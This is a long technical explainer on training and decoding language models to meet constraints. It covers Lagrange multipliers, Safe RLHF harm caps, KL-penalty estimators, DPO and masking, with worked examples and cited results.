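A negative λ is a penalty. The multiplier is also the rate at which the minimum KL divergence from the original model changes as the required percentage increases. At 50%, requiring one more percentage point adds about 0.014 nats, which is λ times 0.01.

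Dymetman's preference for fixing the share makes sense here too. If a base model already names the waiter in half its reviews, a reward of 1.386 raises the share to 80% instead of 50%.

The equivalence does not hold in three situations, the first of which is a hard requirement. As the table shows, no finite reward removes every unwanted text, although λ = 6 leaves only about 1% of them and brings the divergence close to its limit. Khalifa and colleagues replace infinite multipliers with a large finite value, which their theorem allows because finite multipliers can approximate the solution arbitrarily closely.

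Constraints and rewards also differ when the requirements are impossible to meet. If no review can name twelve dishes in under ten words, the constrained problem has no solution. The reward version still has one, and it may seem successful until somebody checks the outputs.

The equivalence between a cap and a penalty can also fail when a method can produce only some distributions. Suppose only three models are available. Model A scores 0 for helpfulness and is never harmful, B scores 4 and is harmful 5% of the time, and C scores 10 and is harmful 10% of the time. With a 5% cap on harm, B is the best choice. With a penalty of λ for each percentage point of harm, the scores become 0, 4 − 5λ and 10 − 10λ. B beats A only if λ is below 0.8 and beats C only if λ is above 1.2, so B is not the best choice at any value of λ.

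If all distributions were available, using A and C half the time each would give a helpfulness of 5 at 5% harm, which is better than B. A neural network's control family may not contain such mixtures. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) therefore uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of any excess over the limit. In the example, a weight of 0.3 on the squared excess lowers C's score to 10 − 0.3 × 25 = 2.5, below B's unchanged score of 4.

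### Fitting the multipliers

For four texts the multiplier follows from the odds. For a real model, Khalifa and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Draw a large batch of texts from the base model and compute their features.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each text the weight exp(λf(y)), or exp(Σλ_i f_i(y)) with several features.
3. Compute the weighted average of each feature, which estimates what its average would be under the distribution with that λ.
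4. Change λ by gradient descent to bring the weighted averages closer to the required ones, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose that 20 of 100 sampled reviews name the waiter. At λ = 0 all weights are equal and the share is 20%. At λ = 1 it is 20e/(80 + 20e), about 40%, and at λ = 2 it is about 65%. The search settles at λ ≈ 1.386, where the share is 50%. Every trial value of λ uses the same 100 reviews, so the model doesn't have to generate new ones.

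This works poorly for rare properties. If one text in a thousand has the property, a batch of 10,000 contains about ten examples, and these have to represent half of the target distribution. Khalifa and colleagues also use a loose stopping rule. They stop when the squared gap between the required and estimated averages falls below 0.01, which permits a gap of up to ten percentage points when there is one constraint.

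### Balancing biographies

Khalifa and colleagues tested distributional constraints on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. They computed the target distribution for a 50% share and trained a model to approximate it. The trained model reached 36.7% according to the paper's table, or 35.6% according to its text.

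Meeting the requirement exactly would take a λ of about 2.5 and a divergence of 0.65 nats, so the target is not far from the base model. The shortfall may come partly from the loose stopping rule and partly from training that didn't reach the target.

They also set requirements for four professions at once, with art and science each to make up 40% of the biographies and business and sports 10% each. Art rose from 10.9% to 31.6% and science from 1.5% to 20.1%, while business fell from 10.9% to 10.2% and sports from 19.5% to 11.9%. Business and sports ended close to their targets, but science fell 20 points short, which is too much for the stopping rule to explain.

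A 50% share of women overall doesn't imply 50% among scientists, because the solution keeps the base model's proportions within each group. If the base model's women are mostly artists, the extra women will be too. In four hybrid experiments, Khalifa and colleagues required every biography to be of one profession and half of them to be of women:

| Profession | Base frequency | KL needed for the profession alone | Frequency after training (target 100%) | Women after training (target 50%) |
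|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 1.74 | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 2.17 | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 2.29 | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 4.42 | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The third column is −ln of the base frequency. The trained model fell further short of the target for rarer professions. There are only four cases, but this pattern is what we would expect if training has trouble moving the model far enough to reach the target.

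### Several requirements at once

Each constraint has its own multiplier, but the multipliers depend on one another. When half of the four reviews name the waiter, the average quality score rises from 0.55 to 0.81, even without a constraint on quality, because the reviews that name the waiter are better on average.

A researcher testing whether readers trust reviews with named waiters would want quality to stay at 0.55. Adding that as another constraint gives a quality multiplier of −2.18 and raises the waiter multiplier from 1.39 to 3.41. The divergence doubles, from 0.22 to 0.44 nats. Fitting the two multipliers separately would give 1.39 for the waiter and 0 for quality, since each value meets its requirement when that requirement is the only constraint.

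Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, write the general problem with two kinds of attribute. Some have fixed weights w_k because the user wants as much of them as possible, and others have multipliers λ_j because the user wants at least a minimum. Both go into one combined reward:

S(x, y) = Σ w_k R_k(x, y) + Σ λ_j R_j(x, y)

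The target distribution then follows from S as it does from any other reward.

Pointwise requirements push the model further from the base model as they accumulate. If ten independent properties each appear in half of the base model's texts, only one text in 1,024 has all ten, and requiring them all means a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the base model. Requirements can also conflict. Gârbacea and Mei report that a method that enforces constraints only softly, by favouring texts related to the required words, is likely to omit some of those words, especially if they have little to do with one another.

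Current models have trouble meeting many requirements at once when these are given as instructions, as the title of *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) suggests. The paper tested 15 models with 36 constraints that a program can check, one of which forbids a letter of the alphabet. GPT-5.2 failed this constraint 493 times, but in 443 of those cases it refused the request as infeasible and used the forbidden letter in its explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed it 628 times. It refused in only three of those cases, and in 566 it attempted the task but used the letter. A single failure rate would not show whether a model had recognised that a set of constraints was impossible or had failed to meet a possible set.

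### Capping expected harm

The most common use of constraints in training is to make a model as helpful as possible while limiting harm. The problem is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( q ‖ p0 ) subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ

where r measures helpfulness, c measures harm and τ is the cap. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that the solution has the familiar form, with r − λc as the reward:

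p_λ(y | x) = p0(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) / Z

This λ is the penalty on harm, measured in units of reward, which is why it is divided by β. It cannot be negative, because a cap on harm never requires more of it.

The expected cost never rises as λ rises. If it is already under the cap τ at λ = 0, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise, a binary search quickly finds the λ at which the expected cost equals τ. This requires that some distribution has an expected cost strictly below τ, which is called Slater's condition.

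For the four reviews at β = 1, suppose that naming the waiter counts as a breach of privacy with a cost of 1, and that the average cost is capped at 0.20. Without the cap, 37% of reviews from the target name the waiter. Raising λ to 0.5 lowers this to 26%, and raising it to 0.86 brings it down to the 20% allowed. Meeting the cap lowers the average reward from 0.94 to 0.79.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that later work in this area is usually compared with. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a reward model on one set of judgements and a cost model on the other. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. Crowdworkers also agreed with one another more often when the questions were separate: 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave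 one overall preference.

Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the model to increase r − λc, and the second raises λ if the average cost is above the cap and lowers it if the cost is below. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful responses, so these improvements were not due to the constraint alone.

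Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values did well on one goal but badly on the other, and even the best ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This is a little puzzling, because if training found the exact optimum, a fixed λ equal to the right multiplier would do equally well. Either the right value lay between those tested or changing λ during training helps the search, but the experiment can't show which.

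Chittepu and colleagues avoid the alternation by sampling responses from the unmodified model and reweighting them to find λ, much as Khalifa and colleagues do. They then use r − λc to choose the best of several samples. For Llama-3.2-3B they found λ = 0.6. Smaller values let the cost exceed the cap, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than was needed to meet it. Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance in their comparison. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, changing λ made little difference, perhaps because its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised reward and cost models).

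### When the multiplier goes wrong

Alternating updates can circle around the solution without reaching it. Li and colleagues show this with a model that has two possible outputs. One output earns a reward of 1 but may appear at most 30% of the time, and the base model already produces it 30% of the time. The optimal solution is to leave the model unchanged, with a multiplier λ of 1 that exactly cancels the reward. With ordinary updates, the model produces the rewarded output too often, so λ rises until the model produces it too rarely, and then the cycle repeats.

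The average over the whole run may be close to the solution, but people deploy the final model. Li and colleagues add a prediction to each update, based on how the last gradient changed, and prove that this makes the final model converge. In their tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method met the safety constraint and the ordinary method did worse. However, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so the gap may be smaller under normal settings.

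A biased measurement causes a different problem. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that answers questions about images, with caps of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. After each step, each multiplier changed by

λ ← λ + 0.5 × (measured rate − cap), kept between 0 and 10

The multiplier can settle at a positive value where the measured rate equals the 10% cap, fall to zero because the rate is already below the cap, or climb to its maximum because the model can't meet the cap. If the scorer overstates the rate by b, the cap enforced on the true rate is 10% − b.

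Han's scorer ranked responses well but gave a refusal rate of 18% when the true rate was 2%, so the effective cap on refusals was −6%, which no model can meet. The refusal multiplier climbed to 2.8 within 80 steps and worked against the harm constraint. Correcting the scorer with a set of labelled responses brought that multiplier to zero. Over three runs, harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts averaged 8.9% with no caps, 7.6% with the uncorrected scorer and 4.8% with the corrected one. Refusals on 100 held-out harmless queries rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, still well under the cap.

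Han also found that a common training method can completely cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores several responses to the same prompt and often divides their rewards by their standard deviation. For a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the scorer's estimate of harm. A larger λ spreads the rewards out, but the division shrinks them by the same factor. In runs that kept the division, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without lowering harm. The remedy is to leave out the division or to standardise reward and cost separately before applying λ.

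Even with a good scorer, the cap applies only to the training prompts. In another of Han's tests, caps of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on held-out prompts. Stricter caps gave safer models, but the model trained with the 5% cap still exceeded it.

### Why a cap on the average doesn't bound any single output

A cap of 2% on harmful responses allows 20,000 of them per million and doesn't limit how harmful each one is. A cap on average cost doesn't limit their number either if costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a cap of zero, although one of the responses is unsafe. They call this safety compensation because a very cautious answer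 to one person offsets a harmful answer to another.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the problem with a pointwise constraint, under which every response must have a cost of at most zero. They replaced it with a constraint on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a constraint on every possible response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the cap on the average. The paper adds a probabilistic guarantee, but it covers only the average, so individual responses can still exceed the cap.

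Peng and colleagues replace c with max(c, 0), so that safe responses count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. The average of max(c, 0) is zero only if every response is safe, so the constraint on each response can be written as a constraint on the average. As with other hard requirements, λ has no natural finite value. Their method only raises it, up to a fixed maximum.

| Starting model | Share of safe responses at the start | Safe RLHF | Peng and colleagues |
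|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, by the cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, by GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, by the cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, by GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

The improvement over Safe RLHF appears with both judges, and average helpfulness didn't fall. But the cost model that gave the higher figures also supplied the training signal, and GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of the responses unsafe (on a partly different set of prompts). Training alone can't eliminate violations, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. A model that samples from its full distribution can therefore always produce a forbidden text, however rarely.

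A less demanding option is to constrain the worst part of the cost distribution. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compares the costs of the trained model's responses with those of the original model, percentile by percentile, and requires the total improvement to reach a minimum. The comparison can give extra weight to the highest costs. One weighting, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the worst fraction of responses.

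With Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 55% of responses as safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with the CVaR weighting. The CVaR models gave more safe responses than the Safe RLHF ones but had a higher average cost, and the reward model rated them less helpful. Two of the seven weightings produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF (92% and 88%). On an unfamiliar set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini chose the CVaR responses only slightly more often than the Safe RLHF ones (29% to 25%, with the rest tied).

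Averages can also hide failures on particular prompts. A model may refuse nearly all dangerous requests and still fail consistently on a rare kind that makes up 1% of the training data. Hounie and colleagues give every training example its own constraint and its own multiplier, so the multiplier for a prompt keeps growing until the model meets that prompt's constraint. For each dangerous prompt, they require the probability of a standard refusal to exceed a threshold.

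A mislabelled or impossible example would then drive its multiplier up without limit. To prevent this, their method can loosen individual constraints, with a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening. In tests on small models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. However, the constraints cover only the training prompts, so a new prompt has no multiplier.

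## How does training the weights solve the problem?

Nobody can draw texts directly from p*. For a given text y, one can compute p0(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is p*(y) times the unknown constant Z, but this only scores an existing text and does not generate a new one. Training therefore adjusts the weights θ to bring the model's distribution p_θ close to p*. The trained model then generates text in the usual way.

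Closeness can again mean either direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, KL(p_θ ‖ p*), is an average over texts sampled from the model, and it is large if the model generates texts that have very low probability under the target. Forward KL, KL(p* ‖ p_θ), is an average over texts sampled from the target, and it is large if some of them have very low probability under the model. Both are zero when p_θ equals p*, so the choice affects the solution only when the model can't match the target.

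Suppose every review is two words long. The target gives 49% each to "crispy pizza" and "creamy soup", and 1% each to "crispy soup" and "creamy pizza". The model picks the adjective and the noun independently, so it can't match the noun to the adjective.

| | Crispy pizza | Creamy soup | Crispy soup | Creamy pizza | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
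| Best model by forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| Best model by reverse KL | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.67 | 2.96 |

The forward-KL model covers both peaks of the target, but half its reviews are nonsense. The reverse-KL model writes sensible reviews but has practically stopped mentioning soup. (Its mirror image, which writes almost only about soup, scores equally well.)

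In real language models, the choice of noun does depend on the adjective before it, but these models can still fail to match other targets. Suppose every review must contain "amazing" and has a fixed length. If the word hasn't appeared by the last position, p* puts it there with certainty. At earlier positions, p*'s probabilities depend on the chance that the word will still appear. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some requirements that are easy to check, no standard language model can match the filtered model. Researchers suspect that the same holds even for requiring a particular word.

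A hard requirement also makes reverse KL useless as a training objective. Softmax gives every forbidden text some probability, so the reverse divergence from the filtered model is always infinite, while forward KL stays finite.

### Policy gradient

Policy gradient, the standard reinforcement-learning procedure, minimises reverse KL to the target for a finite β. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of texts from the current model.
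2. Give each text the penalised reward R(y) = r(y) − β ln( p_θ(y) / p0(y) ).
3. Subtract a baseline, such as the average R of the other texts for the same prompt. The result is the text's advantage, A(y).
4. Change the weights in the direction A(y) ∇ ln p_θ(y), averaged over the batch.

Here ∇ ln p_θ(y) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of y fastest. Texts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely. The average of R is the objective J, so each step that raises J also lowers the reverse KL to p*.

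For the four reviews at β = 1, the model starts as the base model, so the penalty is zero. With the average reward of 0.55 as the baseline, the advantages are −0.55 for the dull review, 0.45 for each decent one and 1.45 for the excellent one. As the excellent review becomes more common, its penalty grows. When the model reaches p*, R is 0.74 for all four reviews, so every advantage is zero and training stops.

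Two popular versions, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and GRPO, also limit how far one batch can move the model. They stop rewarding a change once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old probability leaves a narrow band around 1. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the baseline, while GRPO uses the average reward of each group of responses as the baseline.

### Distributional policy gradient

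Minimising forward KL amounts to ordinary supervised training on texts drawn from p*. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls this intractable because nobody can draw those texts. The distributional policy gradient gets around the problem by drawing from another model and reweighting. Khalifa and colleagues use this version:

1. Draw texts from a proposal model q, which is the base model at first.
2. Give each text the weight P(y)/q(y), where P(y) is p*(y) without the division by Z. The missing constant only changes the step size.
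3. Change the weights of the model in the direction ∇ ln p_θ(y), multiplied by the text's weight.
4. Every so often, estimate whether p_θ is now closer to p* than q is. If so, make p_θ the new proposal.

The last step is important for rare properties. For "amusing", the base model produces one useful text in roughly 17,000 draws, while a partly trained model produces far more. Khalifa and colleagues tested the step on three words of different rarity. Training was much slower when they kept the proposal fixed, especially for the rarest word.

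If q remains the base model and the reward is right-or-wrong, all correct texts have equal weight and wrong ones have none. The procedure then reduces to the common recipe of generating answers, keeping the correct ones and training on them.

### Direct preference optimisation

Both of these procedures need a score for every sampled text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only pairs of texts in which a person has marked the better one. It starts from the formula for p* and solves it for the reward:

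r(x, y) = β ln( p*(y | x) / p0(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

To connect rewards with choices, DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers text y₁ to y₂ is σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). The two texts answer the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. Replacing p* with the model in training gives a loss for each pair, where y₊ is the preferred text and y₋ the rejected one:

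loss = −ln σ( β ln( p_θ(y₊ | x) / p0(y₊ | x) ) − β ln( p_θ(y₋ | x) / p0(y₋ | x) ) )

Training computes four log-probabilities per pair, two from each model, and lowers the average loss by gradient descent. It needs no separate reward model and generates no new text.

For example, the excellent review has a reward 2 higher than the dull one, so at β = 1 people should prefer it σ(2), or 88%, of the time. At the start the two models are equal, so the bracket is zero and the predicted preference is 50%. At p* the bracket is ln(0.177/0.05) − ln(0.239/0.50) = 2, so the predicted preference is the correct 88%.

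But a single pair doesn't determine the whole distribution. A model that writes the excellent review 4% of the time and the dull one 5.4% of the time also has a bracket of 2. It fits the comparisons perfectly, although it writes the preferred review less often than the base model does (5%). Comparisons that link all four reviews would rule this out, but real data covers a tiny part of possible texts.

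Unanimous preferences cause another problem. If people always prefer the excellent review, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the dull one approaches zero. This happens whatever the value of β, so the penalty no longer keeps the model near the base model.

### Other divergences

Policy gradient can minimise other divergences from p* if step 2 uses a different score. The score depends on the ratio u = p*(y)/p_θ(y), which is above 1 for texts the model writes too rarely. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of scores with a parameter α:

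score = ( u^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

This divergence becomes reverse KL as α approaches 1, and it is forward KL at α = 0. At α = 0.5, it is the squared Hellinger distance, up to a constant factor.

| Divergence | Score | Text the model writes 100 times too rarely | Text it writes 100 times too often | Forbidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ln u | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(√u − 1) | 18 | −1.8 | −2 |
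| Forward KL | u − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |

Forward KL gives a huge bonus to texts the model produces too rarely and only a mild penalty to bad ones, so the trained model covers both pizza and soup but also produces some nonsense. The huge bonuses also make training erratic. Kruszewski and colleagues found it unstable for α of about 0.5 or less until they capped the scores.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Lean problems and tested it on 200 others. GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the base model on the first attempt, but the base model had overtaken it by the sixteenth. On one problem, GRPO gave the same proof all 16 times. With α = 0.25, which did best over 256 attempts, only three problems became unsolvable. With α = 0.999, as with GRPO, many problems of medium difficulty became easy, but many hard ones became unsolvable.

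### Seventeen experiments with GPT-2

The trade-off was already visible in 2020, when Khalifa and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to meet 17 pointwise constraints, one at a time. Nine required a single word, such as "Paris" or "Wikileaks". Four required any word from a topic list, such as kitchen or politics, and four required a classifier to label the text as positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait. They compared four methods:

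| Method | What it maximises or imitates | Result over the 17 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Share of texts that meet the constraint | Fast, high satisfaction, but repetitive text very far from GPT-2 |
| REINFORCE with P(y) as the reward | Expected value of P(y) | Fluent text, but often one sentence over and over |
| PPO with a KL penalty, as in Ziegler and colleagues | The objective J | Slightly higher satisfaction than the distributional method, less diversity, unstable |
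| Distributional policy gradient | The filtered model | Closest to GPT-2 and to the target, most diverse, incomplete satisfaction |

Each model trained for the "very positive" constraint generated 10,000 texts. The model trained using REINFORCE with P(y) as the reward produced the same sentence all 10,000 times: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The PPO model produced that sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times. PPO lost diversity like this in 5 of the 17 experiments, despite its KL penalty.

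The comparison somewhat favours the distributional method. One of the main measures was forward KL from the target, which only that method trains to minimise, and its batches were eight times as large. The PPO runs also adjusted β to keep the divergence from GPT-2 near 6 nats. When one text in twenty already has the desired property, the filtered model diverges from GPT-2 by only 3 nats, so a PPO model could collapse substantially without exceeding 6.

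The distributional method also failed to meet the constraints fully, with average satisfaction still rising but below 100% when training stopped. To find out why, Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts from GPT-2 and kept the 4,600 or so that contained "amazing". These are genuine samples from the filtered model, so training on them requires no reweighting. The model that best predicted held-out samples used the word in only 56% of its own texts. Further training raised that share, but the model began to memorise its examples.

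This suggests that imperfect reweighting is only part of the explanation. But it doesn't prove that GPT-2 lacks the capacity, because 4,100 training texts is very few and a larger set might have delayed the memorising.

### A common error in the KL penalty

Training has to estimate the penalty's KL divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ p0), from samples. Two estimates are common:

K1 = ln( p_θ(y) / p0(y) )

K3 = K1 + p0(y)/p_θ(y) − 1

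When training raises the share of positive reviews from 50% to 90%, the estimator K1 gives 0.59 for a positive review and −1.61 for a negative one, while K3 gives 0.14 for a positive review and 2.39 for a negative one. Averaged over the trained model's reviews, both give 0.37 nats, the correct KL divergence from the original model. Many programmers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less.

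However, a correct estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for each text and how often the model writes that text. If a programmer adds the estimate to the loss and uses automatic differentiation, the gradient omits the change in frequency because the software treats the sampled texts as fixed. If the estimate is part of the reward, as in step 2 of policy gradient, the gradient includes only the change in frequency. This is enough for K1 because the omitted part averages to zero.

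The table below shows how much this matters in the example. The slope is the change in the penalty as the log-odds of a positive review rise, and a positive slope pulls the model back towards the base model. The last column reports what Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025) saw when they trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on maths problems.

| Estimate and place | Slope (correct value 0.20) | Training |
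|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable, lower scores |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Putting K3 in the loss gives the slope of the opposite divergence, KL(p0 ‖ p_θ), and putting K3 in the reward gives the correct slope minus the slope of KL(p0 ‖ p_θ). In this example that difference is negative, so the intended penalty pushes the model away from the base model, which may explain the collapses.

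GRPO popularised K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues compared it with K1 in the reward at β = 0.05. For Qwen2.5-7B, scores with K1 were on average 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on university science questions outside the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. Part of the gain may come from K1's weaker penalty, since K3 pulled twice as hard in the example above and lower values of β gave better scores with both estimates. Comparing runs that ended equally far from the base model would settle this.

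Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, plotted reward against divergence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on maths with β = 0.001. Putting K3 in the loss gave a similar curve to using the correct gradient. The two directions of KL are nearly equal when the model has barely moved from its starting point, so the error in K3's gradient does little harm there. The error mattered much more when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, because the two were far apart at the start. Training with K3 made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

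Tang and Munos also point out that many programs compute the penalty token by token and ignore how each token affects the divergence of later ones. Including that effect made the imitation faster. A third estimate, K1²/2, has the wrong average but gives the right gradient when used in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives this result for individual tokens.

### Does training still reduce diversity?

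Training often makes a model's outputs less varied. Many papers blame reverse KL, but they use the term both for the measure of distance from the trained model to the target, as in the pizza example, and for the penalty for moving away from the base model. Changing the penalty also changes the target, as GX-Chen and colleagues stress.

With KL(p0 ‖ q) as the penalty, the target is β p0(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the four reviews, the two penalties give these targets:

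| Penalty | β | Dull | Decent A | Decent B | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q ‖ p0) | 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| KL(p0 ‖ q) | 1 | 0.234 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.370 |
| KL(q ‖ p0) | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| KL(p0 ‖ q) | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.930 |

A forward KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee variety. At β = 1 it makes the excellent review twice as likely as the usual penalty does, and at β = 0.1 both targets concentrate on that review. Like the usual penalty, forward KL also keeps the two decent reviews in their original 2-to-1 ratio.

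Experiments have given conflicting results about which penalty is better. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or with none, became less likely to solve a problem within several attempts. Outside the training domain, the reverse-KL models solved about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, improved success both on one attempt and over several. But in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for maths on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to forward KL keeping the outputs too random.

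It is also hard to tell which KL penalty a GRPO model was trained with. *Beyond Mode Collapse* counts GRPO among the methods that minimise reverse KL, but GRPO's usual K3 term follows the gradient of forward KL for each token. If a GRPO model loses diversity, that is therefore weak evidence against a reverse-KL penalty.

Dymetman offers an explanation that doesn't depend on such coding details. In Dymetman's example, there are three correct answers, and training can reach only two models. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the answers in nearly their original proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. The second model earns 0.05 more reward and diverges from the base model by 0.78 nats more than the first does. It therefore has the higher J whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064, and many training runs use a β far below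 that.

One way to prevent mode collapse is to change the reward so that it no longer favours common outcomes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the model's current probability of that outcome, so a rare success counts for more. The model then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. Outcomes with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 would get 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse and only has to keep the model near the base model.

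### Training without the penalty

Some researchers drop the penalty by setting β to zero when a program can check the answers. They argue that the penalty needlessly restricts models that reason at length, which may have to move far from where they started. Without the penalty, however, all models that are always correct get the same reward, so which one training reaches depends on the starting point, the random samples and the learning algorithm.

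In Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean experiments, GRPO with a penalty (β = 0.1) improved the base model's first attempts less than GRPO without one, but it kept most of the base model's range. Dropping the penalty therefore makes more sense for someone who will use a single answer than for someone who can check hundreds of proofs.

The penalty can also keep training stable. Large training runs often generate text with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so that generation and training can run at the same time. Shah and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. Where training was unstable without a penalty, a β of only 0.005 stabilised it, with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They also cite earlier work in which regularly replacing the reference model with a newer copy closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

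## How can decoding solve it with the model unchanged?

Many users can't retrain the model, and others need a different constraint for every request. Both groups can keep the weights fixed and change how the decoder chooses tokens. This is difficult because p* assigns probabilities to whole texts, while the decoder has to choose each token before the rest of the text exists.

### The exact rule for the next token

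The value function V gives each partial text the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the base model might finish it. For a pointwise constraint, it is the probability that the finished text will meet the constraint. Adding up p* over every text that begins with a given partial text gives

p*(y₁…y_t) = p0(y₁…y_t) V(y₁…y_t) / Z

and dividing by the same expression for one token fewer gives the rule for the next token:

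p*(y_t | y₁…y_{t−1}) = p0(y_t | y₁…y_{t−1}) · V(y₁…y_t) / V(y₁…y_{t−1})

The decoder multiplies each token's base probability by the value function after that token, then divides by the value of the text so far. This division makes the probabilities sum to one, because the value of a partial text is the average of the values one token later. Over a whole text the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the target distribution, p0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the rule for texts that must follow a grammar and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, the standard way to condition a random process on a future event.

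Suppose the dull review and Decent A begin with "The" and the other two begin with "Our". At β = 1, the value is 1.64 after "The" and 3.89 after "Our", and Z is 2.09. The rule gives "The" a probability of 0.80 × 1.64 / 2.09 = 0.63, which is the sum of the target probabilities of the two reviews that begin with it.

The rule matters most when a constraint applies late in the text. Suppose the first token is a or b, each with probability 0.5, and the text must end in x. The base model writes x with probability 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b. These probabilities are the values after a and b, and their average, 0.5, is the value at the start. The exact rule therefore picks a with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9.

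### Why masking distorts the distribution

Most software for structured output uses a simpler method called masking. A parser follows the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The decoder then sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. In the example, masking has no effect on the first token, since a valid text can begin with either a or b. It only affects the second token, which it forces to be x.

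| Text | Base model | Masking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then x | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| a, then another token | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| b, then x | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| b, then another token | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Every masked text is valid, but half of them now begin with b, which the base model rarely follows with x. The masked distribution diverges from the base model by 1.20 nats, although 0.69 would be enough to meet the constraint. The extra 0.51 nats is the masked distribution's divergence from the target.

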